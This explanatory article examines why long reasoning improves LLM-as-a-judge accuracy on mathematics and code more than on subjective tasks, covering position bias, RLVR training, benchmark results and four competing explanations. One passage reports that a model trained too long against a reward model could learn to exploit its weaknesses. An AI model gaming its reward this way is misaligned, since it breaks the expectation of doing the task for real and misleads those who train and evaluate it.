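# Why reasoning helps AI judges more on verifiable tasks than on subjective ones: the competing explanations

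## What judges, reasoning models and verifiable tasks are

Developers often use one large language model (LLM) to grade the output of another, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". They give the judge a question, one or two answers and an instruction to evaluate them, then use its verdicts to rank systems, pick the best of several drafts or supply a reward in training. The practice spread because human graders are slow and expensive. Many judges now write a long chain of reasoning before they give a verdict, which improves their accuracy most when the answers contain mathematics or code. It helps less when quality is a matter of preference, and can even make them less accurate. There are several competing explanations for this difference, and evaluating them requires understanding how a judge works, how a model learns to reason and what makes a task verifiable.

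### What a judge does

A judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. The answers it evaluates are called candidates. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic formats. In pairwise judging, the model reads a question with two candidates, A and B, and names the better one or, if the instructions allow it, declares a tie. In pointwise judging, which the paper calls single answer grading, the model reads one candidate and returns a score, for example out of 10.

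The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as systems are added. Comparing 6 systems with one another takes 15 pairings per question, and comparing 60 takes 1,770. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but the scores may miss small differences between two good answers, and they can shift when the developer changes the judge model. In either format, the prompt can also include a reference answer, a known correct answer that the judge compares with the candidates.

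Researchers test a judge on pairs of candidates in which the better one is already labeled. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute accuracy as the share of pairs on which the judge's choice matches the label. They run the judge on the same pairs with and without reasoning. The reasoning gain is the accuracy with reasoning minus the accuracy without it. A judge that gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right without reasoning and 760 with it has a reasoning gain of 6 percentage points.

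The meaning of a judge's accuracy depends on where the labels come from. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from exam questions, puzzles, competition mathematics and programming tasks with known answers or tests. They had one strong model answer each question several times, and kept only the questions on which at least one attempt was right and at least one was wrong. Each of the resulting 350 pairs holds one correct and one incorrect answer, so the label identifies the correct one. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 questions, many of them open-ended. Accuracy on these labels means agreement with the voters, who did not always agree with each other.

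### Why each pair appears in both orders

Many pairwise judges favour whichever answer appears in a particular position in the prompt, regardless of its content, a well-documented flaw called position bias. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then showing each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1 did so on 23.8%, and on most of the rest it chose whichever answer came first.

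Those models are from 2023, but the problem persists. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that reversing the order of 1,120 answer pairs produced contradictory verdicts 25.3% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. The bias also differs between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 samples from a dataset of machine-written summaries, favouring the second position in 794 of them and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 samples and favoured one position only slightly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality.

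The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Tan and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as an error, because one of the two answers in each of their pairs is always correct.

Under the stricter rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25%, because it has to guess right twice. Reasoning can therefore raise a score either by helping the judge identify the right answer or by making it less sensitive to order. The second effect is plausible, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making the judge write a detailed rationale before its verdict to reduce its reliance on position.

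### Three ways to make a model reason

The oldest way to get a model to reason is through the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a handful of worked examples before a question, and large models then wrote out intermediate steps before answering. In one word problem, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, and the model had to work out how many apples it had now. After examples that gave only the answers, the model answered 27. After examples that also showed the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

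They also tested what the steps contribute. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or gave its reasoning only after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. So neither the extra computation nor the mere presence of an explanation accounted for the benefit. On the easiest problems, which need a single operation, the steps helped very little or made results worse.

A second way is to train the model to write long chains of reasoning without worked examples in the prompt. In an influential case, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer DeepSeek-AI took a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions and rewarded it for reaching correct final answers and using a fixed format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer during training, although the training did not reward length, and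 it began to re-examine its steps and try alternative approaches. A reasoning judge, one that writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict, is usually a model of this kind with a judging instruction in its prompt.

Hybrid models can either reason before answering or answer directly. In the Qwen3 family (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), a flag in the prompt turns "thinking" on or off. With thinking off, the model leaves its reasoning block empty and gives only the answer. Users can also set a budget for the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning reaches that length, the software cuts it off and inserts an instruction to answer based on the reasoning so far.

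Hybrid models are convenient for measuring the reasoning gain because the same model produces both sets of verdicts. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for this reason, and they attribute the differences primarily to reasoning. That is mostly fair, but switching modes changes slightly more than how much the model writes. When the Qwen Team merged the two modes in its flagship models, it trained the thinking mode on mathematics, code, logic and science problems, while the examples for the non-thinking mode also covered creative writing and role-playing. The three small models then learned both modes by imitating larger ones. This difference in training data could therefore partly explain a weak result for the thinking mode on creative writing.

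### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reasoning models are mostly trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, the outputs are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Earlier methods took the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a program that checks the output.

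For the apple problem, the training set stores the problem with its answer, 9. The model writes several solutions, perhaps 16, which differ because each involves some randomness. It must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so the program can find it and compare it with 9. A match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. (For a programming task, the program runs the code against a set of tests.) The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely, and moves on to new problems.

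How large the adjustment should be is a separate matter. A common choice is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which grades each output against the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward of this output − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 solutions pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *RePO* (2025) points out. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time. GRPO and RLVR can be used separately. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model instead of a checking program, and *Tulu 3* did RLVR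 with an older algorithm, PPO.

In its basic form, RLVR rewards only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. This strengthens reasoning habits that tend to produce correct answers, including checking one's work, which could plausibly help a judge. RLVR also needs a way to check answers, which limits what it can teach. When preparing data for the first stage of its reasoning training, the Qwen Team removed queries that were not easily verifiable. It then ran reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems, each with a verifier. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists creative writing and nuanced open-ended dialogue among the areas where applying RLVR remains an open challenge.

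Reasoning models do get some training on preferences. DeepSeek-AI trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions and used it to train DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek-AI found that with more steps, the model could learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

### What makes a task verifiable

A task is verifiable if some procedure can mark its answers right or wrong without relying on anyone's taste. The procedure need not be perfect. Automatic checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, which is the starting point of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A task is subjective if its labels record what people prefer and no independent procedure could settle which answer is better. Many real requests are partly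 verifiable. One of Zheng and colleagues' test questions asks for an engaging travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A short program can check the first letters, but whether the post is engaging depends on the reader's taste.

People often use "verifiable" to mean three things at once: that a right answer exists, that a judge can work it out by reasoning, and that people agree on it. All three are true of the apple sum. The question of Spain's capital has a right answer that people agree on, but a judge can hardly work it out by reasoning. A judge that remembers "Madrid" can mark "Barcelona" wrong at once. One that doesn't remember could look the answer up, but thinking harder won't help. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that judges with and without reasoning usually agree on factual recall.

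Agreement can also vary independently of the other two. A difficult competition problem has a right answer that a strong model can derive, yet Tan and colleagues argue that ordinary annotators, short of time and expertise, may vote for the wrong solution because it is longer or looks more plausible. Conversely, nearly everyone would prefer a competent poem to a garbled one, although no procedure establishes that preference as correct. Readers may well disagree about which of two competent poems is better.

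Suppose one candidate answer to the apple problem is "23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9" and the other is just "The answer is 27". A judge with room to think can re-solve the problem, which means working out the answer itself, getting 9 and seeing which candidate matches. It can also check the candidates without producing its own answer. The first candidate's subtraction and addition are each easy to confirm. The second candidate's 27 cannot be right, because the cafeteria used more apples than it bought and so must end up with fewer than 23.

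Now suppose the request was for a short poem about the first snow of winter, and the candidates are these:

> The snow came down without a sound
> and laid its white across the ground;
> by noon the children's boots had made
> a map of everywhere they played.

> First snow. The neighbour's car
> is a soft animal.
> Nobody has told the bins
> what day it is.

A judge can reason at length about these poems, noting that the first has four lines of eight syllables in rhymed couplets and is tidy and a bit familiar, while the second has no rhyme and is odder. But these observations don't determine a verdict unless the judge knows how much tidiness and oddness should count, and the request doesn't specify that. The judge could try to predict which poem most readers would choose, and reasoning might help with that, but it would have no calculation to check its guess against. Extra reasoning can also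 lead to a worse verdict by bringing in considerations irrelevant to the comparison, as it did in some of the failures that Zhang and colleagues examined.

If the user had asked for rhymed couplets, the comparison would be partly verifiable, because the judge could check the rhymes and establish that the second poem fails. Tan and colleagues would then prefer the first poem, since they rank following instructions above correctness and correctness above style. A reader who liked the second poem more might still vote for it, and if the labels came from such readers, a judge that decided by the rhymes would be marked wrong.

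## The gap in reasoning gains and what each explanation predicts

The main evidence for the gap comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran three sizes of Qwen3 as judges on three benchmarks, with reasoning on and off. On all three benchmarks, reasoning improved the verdicts most on mathematics and code. It helped little on safety and knowledge, and sometimes made the verdicts worse. There are few comparable tests on larger commercial models, and their results are more mixed.

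### What the Qwen3 comparison found

The benchmarks differ in content. Of the 620 JudgeBench pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, about a quarter are mathematics or code and half are college-level multiple-choice questions. In RewardBench, almost half of the 2,985 pairs are mathematics or code, and the rest cover general chat and the refusal of harmful requests. Only a tenth of the 1,763 items in RewardBench 2 are mathematics, and most of the others concern factual errors, safety and whether an answer stays on topic.

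The table gives the overall accuracy of each judge and of two Llama-based models that Zhang and colleagues added to check a second model family.

| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reasoning gain (points) | Tokens used, relative to no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.04% | 78.35% | 8.31 | about 19 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.96% | 86.50% | 4.54 | about 6 times |
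| Qwen3-8B | 82.20% | 87.86% | 5.66 | about 6 times |
| Llama-based pair, 8B | 67.32% | 79.93% | 12.61 | about 4 times |

The 8B model gains more than the 4B, so the gain does not fall steadily with size. According to Zhang and colleagues, larger models have less headroom, which is the improvement possible from always picking the better of the two modes for each pair. Larger models already get more pairs right without reasoning. Reasoning removes a fairly stable share of the errors that remain (28%, 25% and 32% at the three Qwen3 sizes).

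The judge "without reasoning" is still prompted to write a short explanation before its verdict, so the gain compares long reasoning with brief reasoning. The gain might be different against a judge that replied with a single letter. The Llama-based pair consists of two separately trained models, an ordinary instruction-following model and one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so its larger gain includes the effect of that extra training.

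The categories also don't exactly match the distinction between verifiable and subjective tasks. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench all have right answers, yet reasoning helped judges little on them. These results alone therefore can't show that reasoning fails to help on subjective tasks.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of subjective writing preferences. Their mean accuracy was 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%, and the models with built-in reasoning had no consistent advantage. But those models may also differ from the others in ways besides reasoning. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of answers about images, includes a cleaner comparison because one of its model families, InternVL3.5, can switch thinking on and off within the same model. Thinking improved its verdicts more on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended generation, and a second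 family showed the same pattern. Smaller models benefited more than larger ones.

### Three patterns in individual verdicts

Zhang and colleagues also read individual verdicts and found three recurring patterns. In one, reasoning helps because the verdict depends on explicit verification. For example, one JudgeBench problem requires finding how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the total is 8. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, even though that answer miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation, got 8 and chose the correct answer.

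Reasoning is redundant when the better answer is obvious from the text. When asked about the colour of Mars, one candidate attributed it to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge spotted the mistake both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning can also make a judge's verdicts worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the judge widening the scope of its evaluation. Their example is a medical multiple-choice question with several plausible options, one of which involved testing vibration sense with a 128 Hz tuning fork. Without reasoning, the judge chose the correct candidate, partly because that candidate had settled on a single option. With reasoning, the judge decided that the question was mainly about vibration sense, took the tuning fork to be the right answer and chose the candidate that had picked it. This looks like a widening of scope, but the judge could equally have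 solved the problem itself and got it wrong.

These examples are hand-picked, and there is no count of how often each pattern occurs. There is some indirect evidence that harmful reasoning is not limited to isolated cases. Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small network that takes a question and its two candidates and decides whether the judge should reason. With the Llama-based pair, the router reached 80.87% accuracy while using about 30% fewer tokens than a judge that always reasoned, which reached 79.93%. The router could be more accurate only if the judge did better without reasoning on some pairs and something in the text helped to identify them. Letting the judge itself decide did not work, because all three Qwen3 models chose reasoning on more than 99% of pairs.

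### Tests on larger models

An 8B model is small by current standards, and a stronger judge might need less help from reasoning or make better use of it. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of on-off comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its 1,331 pairs of answers cover Chinese legal tasks from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 86.18% to 86.85% and Gemini's from 82.34% to 82.95%. Among the smaller judges, Qwen3-4B gained 1.7 points and Qwen3-14B gained 0.9. Qwen3-8B lost 0.9 points, although it had gained 5.7 on Zhang and colleagues' mix of tasks.

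Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually improves performance, but the differences are very small. Judging each pair in both orders gave 2,662 verdicts, and Claude's gain amounts to 18 of them. The results for individual tasks are even less reliable. Only 124 pairs test legal writing, where both commercial models gained proportionally more than they did overall. That seems to contradict the usual pattern, but the gains are only three verdicts for Claude and five for Gemini.

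Reasoning has a much larger effect, in both directions, on the evaluation of computer-use agents, which are models that operate a desktop through clicks and keystrokes. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models read the full record of an agent's work. For every step, the judge labeled which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. They compared these labels with human ones using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" labels.

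For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, going from no reasoning to the maximum raised the completion score from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered the feasibility score from 67.5 to 61.9. The mid-sized Terra showed the same split, with completion rising from 82.8 to 94.8 and feasibility falling from 65.2 to 62.0. Feasibility scores fell because reasoning made Sol's judgments more optimistic about what the agent could achieve. Human annotators called the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at the maximum. The scores are not perfectly comparable across settings, because Wang and colleagues count a label only when the judge got the preceding one right, so each score is based on a different set of steps.

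Other studies vary the amount of reasoning instead of switching it off. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again with about four times as much reasoning. Its agreement with the labels was 84% both times. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at very high effort. So even in mathematics, a strong judge can reach a point where more reasoning doesn't improve its agreement with the labels. *AJ-Bench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking than without it when it could use tools to inspect the work it was judging.

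None of these studies tests a frontier model with and without reasoning on both mathematics and questions of taste. The gap is well supported for small open models, but it is only a reasonable extrapolation for the largest ones.

### The four explanations as arguments

One explanation concerns what a judge does while it reasons. On this view, it re-solves the problem:

1. A reasoning judge works out its own answer and prefers the candidate that matches it.
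2. Long reasoning makes a model much better at working out answers in mathematics and code.
3. A subjective task has no single answer to work out, so there is nothing to match.
4. Therefore, reasoning improves judging on verifiable tasks about as much as it improves solving, and does little on subjective ones.

The argument depends on its first premise. The judge in the factors-of-7 example did calculate the answer, but a judge could instead find the miscount by checking the candidate's steps. The argument can also explain the weak results on knowledge questions, to the extent that those questions test recall.

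The training explanation starts earlier, with how the judge acquired its skills:

1. RLVR rewards a model for habits that produce checkable answers, such as careful calculation and testing each step.
2. These habits carry over to judging only when the judging calls for similar operations.
3. Predicting what people will prefer calls for different ones.
4. Therefore, reasoning helps a judge on verifiable tasks. On subjective tasks it helps little, or leads the judge to apply habits that don't fit.

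Zhang and colleagues favour part of this account. They interpret their results as evidence that reasoning skills learned from solving problems transfer to judging, even when the model has not been trained as a judge. The account still depends on whether the transfer is as narrow as the second premise requires.

A different possibility is that reasoning does help on subjective tasks and that the labels hide it:

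1. On a subjective task, the label records what one person or a group preferred, and other people would have chosen differently.
2. This disagreement sets an agreement ceiling, the highest accuracy that any judge can reach. If 70% of readers prefer one of two poems and the label records the choice of one random reader, a judge that always picks the more popular poem will be right 70% of the time.
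3. Judges without reasoning are already close to the ceiling.
4. Therefore, even a real improvement in judgment can hardly show up as higher accuracy.

The third premise is the weak one here. In *Beyond Correctness*, specialised reward models averaged 58.2% on the writing pairs, so the ceiling must be at least that high, and the language-model judges, at 53.9%, still had room to improve. Sol had far more room to improve on the feasibility labels in OSWorld-Pro, where it scored between 61.9 and 67.5. A second person who labelled the same steps independently scored 91.6 on the same measure. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is harder for judges because it is more subjective, but human disagreement can explain only a small part of Sol's shortfall.

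The last explanation blames the choice of test items:

1. Benchmark builders need labels they can defend, so they favour items with a known right answer, and they can make those items as hard as they like.
2. Where there is no right answer, they can get reliable labels by choosing pairs in which one candidate is plainly better.
3. A judge can get such pairs right without reasoning, which leaves little for reasoning to add.
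4. Therefore, part of the measured gap comes from comparing hard verifiable items with easy subjective ones.

This argument is plausible for some categories, but it doesn't fit the knowledge questions in JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues selected those pairs in the same way as the mathematics pairs, so comparing the two categories doesn't mean comparing hard verifiable items with easy subjective ones. The agreement ceiling doesn't fit the knowledge questions either, because their labels don't depend on anyone's preference.

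### How the explanations fit together

All four explanations could be correct at once, so the main question is how much of the gap each one accounts for. RLVR may train models to solve problems, and a judge may use that skill by re-solving the problem it is judging. Disagreement among annotators and the choice of items may each hide some of whatever reasoning adds on subjective tasks.

The re-solving and training explanations differ on where reasoning can make a judge worse. Re-solving predicts losses mainly on problems that have an answer, because a judge that reaches a wrong answer will reject a correct candidate. It gives no particular reason to expect losses in matters of taste. The training explanation allows losses on both kinds of task, since a judge can misapply its habits anywhere.

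Disagreement in the labels can only shrink a gain. Suppose a judge picks the answer that most people prefer with probability *a*, and a label departs from the majority at random with probability *e*. The judge agrees with the label when both follow the majority or both depart from it:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

The measured gain is therefore (1 − 2*e*) times the real one. If one label in five differs from the majority, a real gain of 10 points is measured as 6. If most labels match the majority, a real gain can appear as a loss only by chance in a small sample. Easy items leave little room for improvement, but they don't make a judge worse either. So the explanation for Sol's drop on feasibility must involve the judge's own reasoning.

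The explanations also predict different results if researchers change the judge, the labels or the items. Each column in the table assumes that its explanation is the only one that applies. Saturated items are those on which judges already score so high that an improvement hardly shows. A rubric is a list of separate criteria for marking an answer.

| Change | Re-solving | Training | Agreement ceiling | Choice of items |
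|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge receives a reference answer | The gain on verifiable tasks nearly disappears | The gain shrinks, but survives where the judge must still check steps | No change | No change, unless accuracy nears 100% |
| The judge trains on preference labels | No new gain on subjective tasks | The gain on subjective tasks grows | The gain on subjective tasks stays small | No change |
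| Many annotators label each pair and the majority decides | No change | No change | The gain on subjective tasks grows | No change |
| Researchers remove saturated items | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap remains, since disputed items stay in | The gap narrows |
| The judge receives a rubric | The gain on subjective tasks grows only for criteria with an answer to work out | The gain on subjective tasks grows, because criteria turn judging into checking | The gain grows only if the annotators used the same rubric | No change |

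*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small judge models a question, its reference answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Thirteen of the judges were tested both with a limit of 10 tokens for the whole response and with room for 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The short response was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on mathematics, while reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general tasks, which mostly test common sense. This reverses the usual pattern. Re-solving predicts the mathematics result, because a judge that has the answer no longer needs to find it.

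The result is hard to interpret because the prompts differed in what they told the judge to consider. The quick prompt told it to consider only the final answer, which alone determined the label, while the longer prompt invited it to examine the steps. Reasoning also raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.43% to 94.55% on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The judge had the reference answer there as well, so the 23-point gain must have come from something other than finding the answer.

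Reference answers can help even a judge that reasons. In Huang and colleagues' legal tasks, a reference raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 87.50% to 96.11% on decisions such as predicting a criminal sentence. Claude reasoned both with and without the reference, so the comparison can't show whether the reference would have reduced the benefit of reasoning.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) comes closer to testing this on frontier models. Ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, graded answers to 600 very hard exam questions with access to the correct answers. Raising their reasoning effort from low to medium changed accuracy by only 0.1 points on average. This is weak support for the re-solving prediction, because a judge on low effort still reasons and the average accuracy of 96.5% left little room for a gain. The labels also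 came partly from the judges' own majority verdicts, which would tend to make different settings look equally accurate.

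## Judging by solving the problem again

A re-solving judge works out its own answer and chooses the candidate that matches it. If neither matches, the judge has to guess which is better.

In the apple problem, a judge that makes the same mistake as the second candidate gets 27 and picks the wrong answer. A judge that forgets the 20 apples used for lunch gets 29, which matches neither candidate's answer.

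### How accurate a re-solving judge would be

Suppose one candidate is right and the other wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the judge's own answer matches the right candidate and *q* the probability that it matches the wrong one. The judge is then undecided with probability 1 − *p* − *q*, and half of its guesses are right:

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)/2 = (1 + *p* − *q*)/2

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, the judge is right 70% of the time. If long reasoning raises *p* to 0.9 and lowers *q* to 0.05, its accuracy rises to 92.5%. The reasoning gain of 22.5 points is smaller than the 30-point rise in the share of problems it solves, because the judge was already guessing correctly on half of the undecided pairs.

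The formula also predicts what happens on tasks where reasoning doesn't help. On a question of pure recall, thinking longer doesn't change *p* or *q*, so the gain is zero. On a subjective task there is nothing to match, so *p* and *q* are both zero and the judge is right half the time, with or without reasoning. Real judges usually do somewhat better than that, so they must have other ways of deciding. Re-solving can therefore explain the accuracy a judge gains from reasoning, but not the accuracy it has without reasoning.

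### When the judge repeats the candidate's mistake

A judge's wrong answer does the most damage when it matches the wrong candidate's answer. If *c* is the share of the judge's wrong answers that match the wrong candidate's, then *q* = (1 − *p*)*c*. In both examples above, *c* is one half, which would be far too high if models made mistakes at random. On a question with one right option and nine wrong ones, two random mistakes would match one time in nine, and on an open-ended calculation they would hardly ever match.

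Models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. On another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. For a re-solving judge with *p* = 0.6, raising *c* from 12.7% to 42.3% lowers accuracy from 77.5% to 71.5%.

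The mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and architectures. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but a strong candidate is more likely to have made the same ones.

They also simulated a judge that marks answers only by comparing them with its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected every right answer to a question it had got wrong.

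Real judges show some of the same weaknesses. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models mark solutions as correct or incorrect, including their own and those of related models. The more a judge's own solutions resembled a candidate's, the more often it accepted wrong answers. For the strongest reasoning models, filtering their own solutions brought almost no improvement, while filtering those of unrelated models brought the most. Re-solving would produce this pattern, since a model that solves the same problem twice will often repeat its mistake and then approve it. But a judge that finds its own style of argument convincing would also produce it, without solving anything.

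The most recent evidence on shared errors comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measures the correlation between different judges' errors on the same pairs. The correlation is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always err together. It averaged 0.21 among ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it averaged 0.56 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2.

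Those three frontier judges were each right on 91–93% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs, but they were both wrong on about 5%, 7.7 times as often. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the open-weight judges' errors, left the correlation among the frontier judges' errors almost unchanged on these pairs, so shared difficult items don't seem to explain it.

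If frontier models also share mistakes when one writes the answer and another judges it, *q* could remain a large part of the judge's error rate even when the two models come from different companies. This is an inference, because Hossain and colleagues didn't compare the judges' own answers with the candidates'. Shared errors also don't show that the judges were solving the problem again, since the three frontier judges had a correlation of 0.60 even on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences where there is usually no answer to work out.

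Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can help. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Their ten open-weight judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier judges to 1.4. If most of a panel re-solves a problem and gets the same wrong answer, the majority vote will also be wrong.

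### The same models as solvers and as judges

JudgeBench allows a more direct test, because it counts contradictory verdicts as errors, which removes most of the credit for guessing. Suppose that an undecided judge merely follows position and so gets the pair wrong. It is then right only when its own answer matches the right candidate, so its accuracy falls from (1 + *p* − *q*)/2 to *p*, which is simply its accuracy as a solver. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, that means 60% instead of 70%. (This assumes that the judge reaches the same answer in both runs.)

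Tan and colleagues made this comparison with four models from 2024. They had each model solve the benchmark's questions directly and compared the results with its accuracy as a judge. They prompted the judge to write its own answer before assessing the candidates, which should favour re-solving.

| Model | Overall, as solver | Overall, as judge | Mathematics, as solver | Mathematics, as judge | Coding, as solver | Coding, as judge |
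|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.57% | 56.57% | 58.93% | 75.00% | 73.81% | 59.52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57% | 64.29% | 60.71% | 66.07% | 88.10% | 64.29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71% | 56.86% | 67.86% | 69.64% | 66.67% | 50.00% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29% | 47.14% | 37.50% | 64.29% | 64.29% | 26.19% |

One of these numbers differs from the published table, which gives Llama's solver score in mathematics as 63.27%. No whole number of correct answers out of 56 mathematics problems produces that percentage. It is possible for the 98 reasoning puzzles, and the score published for the puzzles is possible for the mathematics problems, so the two scores were almost certainly swapped.

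The overall scores look like good evidence that judges re-solve the problem. Three of the four models are within about two points of the predicted value, and better solvers are generally better judges. GPT-4o's result is less informative because the benchmark consists of questions that GPT-4o gets right only some of the time, but that doesn't apply to Claude.

Claude solved 226 of the 350 questions and judged 225 of the pairs correctly, but the two scores differ more within categories. In coding, it judged ten fewer pairs correctly than the number of questions it solved, and in the other categories combined it judged nine more. These differences happen to cancel in the totals, whereas a judge that only solved the problems again would have matching scores in each category.

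In mathematics, some judges score higher than they could by only solving the problem again and guessing when undecided. Suppose that GPT-4o never matched a wrong candidate and, whenever it was undecided, guessed at random in each order of the candidates. It would guess right in both orders a quarter of the time, which would raise its accuracy from 58.93% to about 69%. It actually scored 75%. The same calculation gives Gemini a limit of 53%, but it scored 64%, while Claude and Llama stayed within their limits. Some of the judges must therefore get information from the candidates themselves, perhaps by finding a faulty step or adopting a method they wouldn't have thought of alone.

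A simpler prompt gives similar evidence. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to name the better answer, without explaining its choice, it judged 37 of the 56 mathematics pairs correctly. It got 33 right when it solved the problems itself and had room to work them out. The difference is small, but a judge that writes almost nothing has little opportunity to re-solve a competition problem. When told to write its own answer and analyse the candidates, GPT-4o judged 42 pairs correctly, so this extra work does seem to help.

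In coding, the judges do worse than this explanation predicts. All four models wrote correct programs more often than they recognised them, and Gemini's score fell from 64% to 26%. A likely reason is that programs are harder to compare than numerical answers, because two correct programs may look nothing alike. A judge that has written a working program still has to determine whether each candidate would behave the same way, and these judges couldn't run the code.

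Longer reasoning seems to overcome that difficulty. Tan and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge at low and high reasoning effort. Its accuracy rose from 83.33% to 100% in coding and from 69.39% to 89.80% on reasoning puzzles, but only from 83.93% to 87.50% in mathematics and from 62.99% to 67.53% on knowledge questions. In coding, that means it judged seven more pairs correctly out of 42. The small gain on knowledge questions fits the re-solving explanation, and the large gain in coding would fit too if the model used the extra reasoning to trace each program step by step. But the comparison with solvers didn't include o3-mini, so it isn't clear whether its judging improved along with its solving.

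Lu and colleagues found a similar partial match between judging and solving with more models and tasks. Judging accuracy rose with solving accuracy, both across models and across tasks. But judges did better than their solving ability would suggest on competition mathematics, school mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle, and worse on knowledge and common sense. If judges only solved each problem again, the two groups of tasks shouldn't differ in this way. A completed Sudoku is easy to check even for someone who couldn't have filled it in.

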